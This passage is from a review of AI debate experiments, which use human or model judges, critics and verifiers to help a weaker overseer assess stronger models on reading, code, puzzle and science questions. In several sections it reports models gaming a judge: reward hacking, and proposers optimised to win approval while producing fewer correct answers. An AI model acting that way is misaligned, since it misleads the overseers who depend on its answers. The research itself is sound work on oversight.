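Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable accuracy was 92.5%. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, although selecting them after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Bowman was reassured by the overall result but worried that, after months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. Bowman thinks the consultancies were longer because a judge with only one adviser has to ask many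 more questions to avoid missing something.

The debaters did choose which excerpts the judge saw, which is a little like choosing which part of an argument to examine. But the study didn't compare their excerpts with ones chosen by the judge or at random. The task also limits how much the debaters can argue, because in a long enough debate they end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore them.

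*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also let human judges ask questions. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a factual claim was true, citing sources they had been given. In the consultancy version, one GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the discussion. According to the paper, debate helped the judges assess the claims, but here too they based their verdicts on the whole conversation.

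### Replacing people with models

Researchers soon used language models as judges too. Bowman describes early work at Anthropic in which two debaters based on Claude 2 each wrote one long argument. The judge was a version of Claude 2 trained on the correct answers. As the debaters learned to win, the judge became more accurate. The optimised debaters gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so they should beat the original ones about 64% of the time.

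In 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden-text task with debaters optimised to be persuasive. According to Quanta Magazine, model judges that hadn't seen the text were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, and found smaller gains.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with three kinds of consultancy, which helps show where such gains come from.

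| What the judge read | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| A consultant for each side, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from letting judges read a case for each side. Letting the speakers answer each other added only 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. The researchers also trained a model for one-turn debates, and judges were about as accurate with these as with two-turn debates.

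This result does not necessarily count against recursive debate, which depends on later turns, because the debaters did not have to narrow their dispute in the second turn. They could use it to repeat their best points, much as OpenAI's debaters did before they had a fixed format.

### When the judge can see the whole answer

In the story experiments, debaters can help just by quoting a sentence the judge hasn't seen. They can't do this when the judge already has all the evidence but has trouble assessing it, as with a computer program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

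One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend something it believes is false. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The judge's score was *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 80% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of 44%.

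| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Effect of debate on macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small changes aren't. The gain also depends on the instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

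Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails or an example that a proposed puzzle rule doesn't fit. This is the closest these experiments come to the opponent's role in recursive debate, because the critic was telling the judge where to look.

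But the judge still has to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adding a critic also made these judges much less likely to check the solution themselves. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it.

Elasky and colleagues first concluded that debate helps when the critic assesses solutions better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's claims. They didn't think the judge's raw ability explained the pattern. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they add a mathematics task and say instead that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability. Five pairings are too few to decide between these explanations, particularly since a more capable judge is probably also more likely to check the critic's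 claims.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, so anyone using debate to grade answers could leave them out. Recursion may still be needed for larger arguments, because these judges could see the entire solution and check the critic's counterexample directly, which a judge could not do with an argument that has ten thousand leaves.

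### Debate as a training signal

If people want to use debate for training, they need the trained model's answers to be right, as well as an accurate judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used *best-of-N* sampling to study this without training anything. The proposer writes many solutions and keeps the one that does best with the judge, which imitates the pressure that training would apply. The critic can do the same with its critiques.

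This is expensive even on a small scale. The researchers used 28 questions covering programming, formal proofs in the language Lean, and logic puzzles. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When the proposer chose its programs to please the judge directly, the judge approved more of them but fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect on the programming questions. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer further increased accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. To test whether debate helped only because it involved more writing, the researchers let the proposer think alone, using as much text as the longest debate. Debate still did better than this extra thinking on programs and puzzles, but worse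 on proofs.

Choosing the strongest critiques was not clearly better than using an ordinary critique from a model told to criticise. The researchers say that their sample may be too small to detect a benefit, and that a strong critic might matter more once the proposer has learned to exploit a weak one.

They also noticed a problem with having the critic write without any private reasoning first, which they did to save money. The critic often announced several flaws, realised that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point the judge was suspicious of it. A selection rule might well damage an opponent's credibility in the same way if it made them name a false subclaim before working out which one was false.

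*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In one of its protocols, the judge reads Alice's solution to a mathematics question and decides whether her original final answer is correct. Bob takes no part, but he wins if it is incorrect. The judge has no calculator or search engine. It must count the solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, partly because Alice might cite theorems that don't exist, so she can lose even when her answer is correct. The reward depends on her whole solution, and nobody chooses a part of it to examine.

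### A verifier that picks the weakest subclaim

In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model, the verifier, reads them and then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim that seems most suspicious or least justified. After a challenge, the prover defends that subclaim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. The exchange can last up to 12 turns.

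The verifier here is a judge who chooses which part to examine. The prover defends the answer it thinks is best and isn't trying to deceive the judge.

The purpose is to find out which answers people can rely on. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. It covered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that non-specialists find hard even with web access.

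| Method | Model calls per question | Answers marked reliable | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku challenges Sonnet's subclaims | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Sonnet plays both roles in one response | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Sonnet answers eight times and all eight answers agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

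The verifier separated good answers from doubtful ones fairly well, but it didn't make Sonnet more accurate overall. Sonnet got 76.8% of all its answers right, compared with 78.8% when it played both roles. Asking the same question eight times gave a more accurate set of reliable answers, though it took more than twice as many calls as the basic version.

Repeated sampling and the required challenge caught different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, but the verifier did not mark eight of those 12 answers as reliable. On the 107 questions where both methods approved the answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

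Sedoc and colleagues think the subclaims are useful in themselves, because the answers Sonnet marked reliable were still right 84% of the time in a version where it had to challenge its own argument. But that version also used subclaims. To find out whether splitting helped, they would have to let the verifier challenge an unsplit argument.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the same two models produced the opposite result. The answers that Haiku accepted without a change were right less often (15.2%) than the others (22.3%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did much better on 513 questions, with 59% of the accepted answers right and 31% of the others. Even with this pair, accepted answers to engineering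 questions were right less often than the others, although there were only 25 such questions.

We would expect this if a judge who doesn't understand the subject has no good way to choose which subclaim to examine. But Haiku both picked the subclaims and assessed the replies, so it might have picked well and then accepted a bad defence. Letting a stronger model pick the subclaim while Haiku still gave the verdict would help to distinguish these explanations.

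Another comparison in the study suggests that persistence matters. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, a small verifier called Flash-Lite averaged about two rounds per question, while GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier averaged about 14. Accepted answers were right 97.3% of the time with either verifier. Of the answers that the verifier did not accept, 90.7% were right with Flash-Lite, compared with 80% with GPT-5.5-pro. However, the GPT-5.5-pro version also allowed up to six attempts per question, so the verifier wasn't the only difference.

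### Training a prover and an estimator

Only one of these studies tried to run prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) started both roles from the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and used questions from QuALITY. Each debate was about the claim that a particular answer was correct. A stronger model replaced the human judge and checked the leaf statement several times.

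Training produced no clear improvement in the estimator's accuracy, which stayed at around 60%, and it barely changed the prover. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, although it had access to the whole passage.

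Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from them in training. They argue that the failure isn't merely due to scale, but their results don't establish this. A model that can't produce sensible subclaims can't play the game under any incentives, and they list model size, limited computing power and shallow argument trees among the study's limitations.

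Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, instead of giving it the negative of the prover's reward. Those verdicts would not be available in this way for questions that nobody can check. The researchers didn't plant any hidden flaws, so they couldn't test whether stating probabilities protects against obfuscated arguments. The study suggests that the protocol may be hard to train, but it leaves open how capable models would do.

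For comparison, they describe a conventional debate of the same depth in which the opponent picks the subclaim to attack, but they report no results for it. Even with results, it would be hard to say what caused a difference, because the opponent both stops giving probabilities and takes over the choice of subclaim from the prover.

### Comparing selection rules on the same arguments

None of the studies reviewed here compares selection rules on the same arguments. The closest is probably the image game in Irving and colleagues' original paper, in which a weak judge had to classify a picture from a few pixels. The judge did better when debaters chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random. But pixels are evidence, not claims that could be false, so the debaters never had to find an error in someone else's argument.

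A direct comparison would need a collection of arguments that stay the same while the selection rule changes. It could work like this:

1. A model writes several hundred argument trees for questions with known answers, half of them defending a wrong answer.
2. The researchers fix the trees and find out which statements and inferences are false. Programs and formal proofs would be good material, since a computer can do much of the checking.
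3. For each tree, the author, an opponent, the judge and a random draw each choose a path to a leaf.
4. The same judge, or an equally skilled one who hasn't seen the tree before, decides each leaf after reading the same amount of context.
5. Other judges read the whole argument without any selection, for the same length of time.

The last step would test whether splitting helps, and the others would test the selection rule. The researchers should record separately whether each path reached a false statement and whether the judge recognised it. If the opponent's path usually reaches the error and the judge's path usually misses it, the judge chooses badly. If both paths reach it and the judge still approves the argument, a different selection rule won't help.

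They would also need to count how many entirely true arguments each rule defeats, since an opponent can exploit the judge's errors.

A few dozen debates would be enough to detect some differences. In a tree with three subclaims per split and four levels, choosing subclaims at random reaches a single false leaf about 1% of the time, compared with 66% for an opponent who chooses correctly in 90% of rounds. For smaller differences in the final verdicts, such as 80% versus 85% accuracy, the researchers would need about 900 debates per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if using the same arguments makes the comparison more precise. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours of human judging per rule, so they would probably use model judges for most debates and people for a sample.

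The collection should include both obfuscated arguments and arguments whose errors an opponent can recognise, because the results would probably differ. The effect of stating probabilities would also need a separate test, in which the opponent states them in only some debates and the same party always chooses which subclaim to examine.

Fixed arguments don't show how debaters adapt to the rules. This matters because a debater who expects a random draw, for example, has a reason to rely on as few false statements as possible. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train debaters separately under each rule and let them write new arguments. Arcadia Alignment's sampling method might give an early indication with fewer resources. The group says it is particularly interested in protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.
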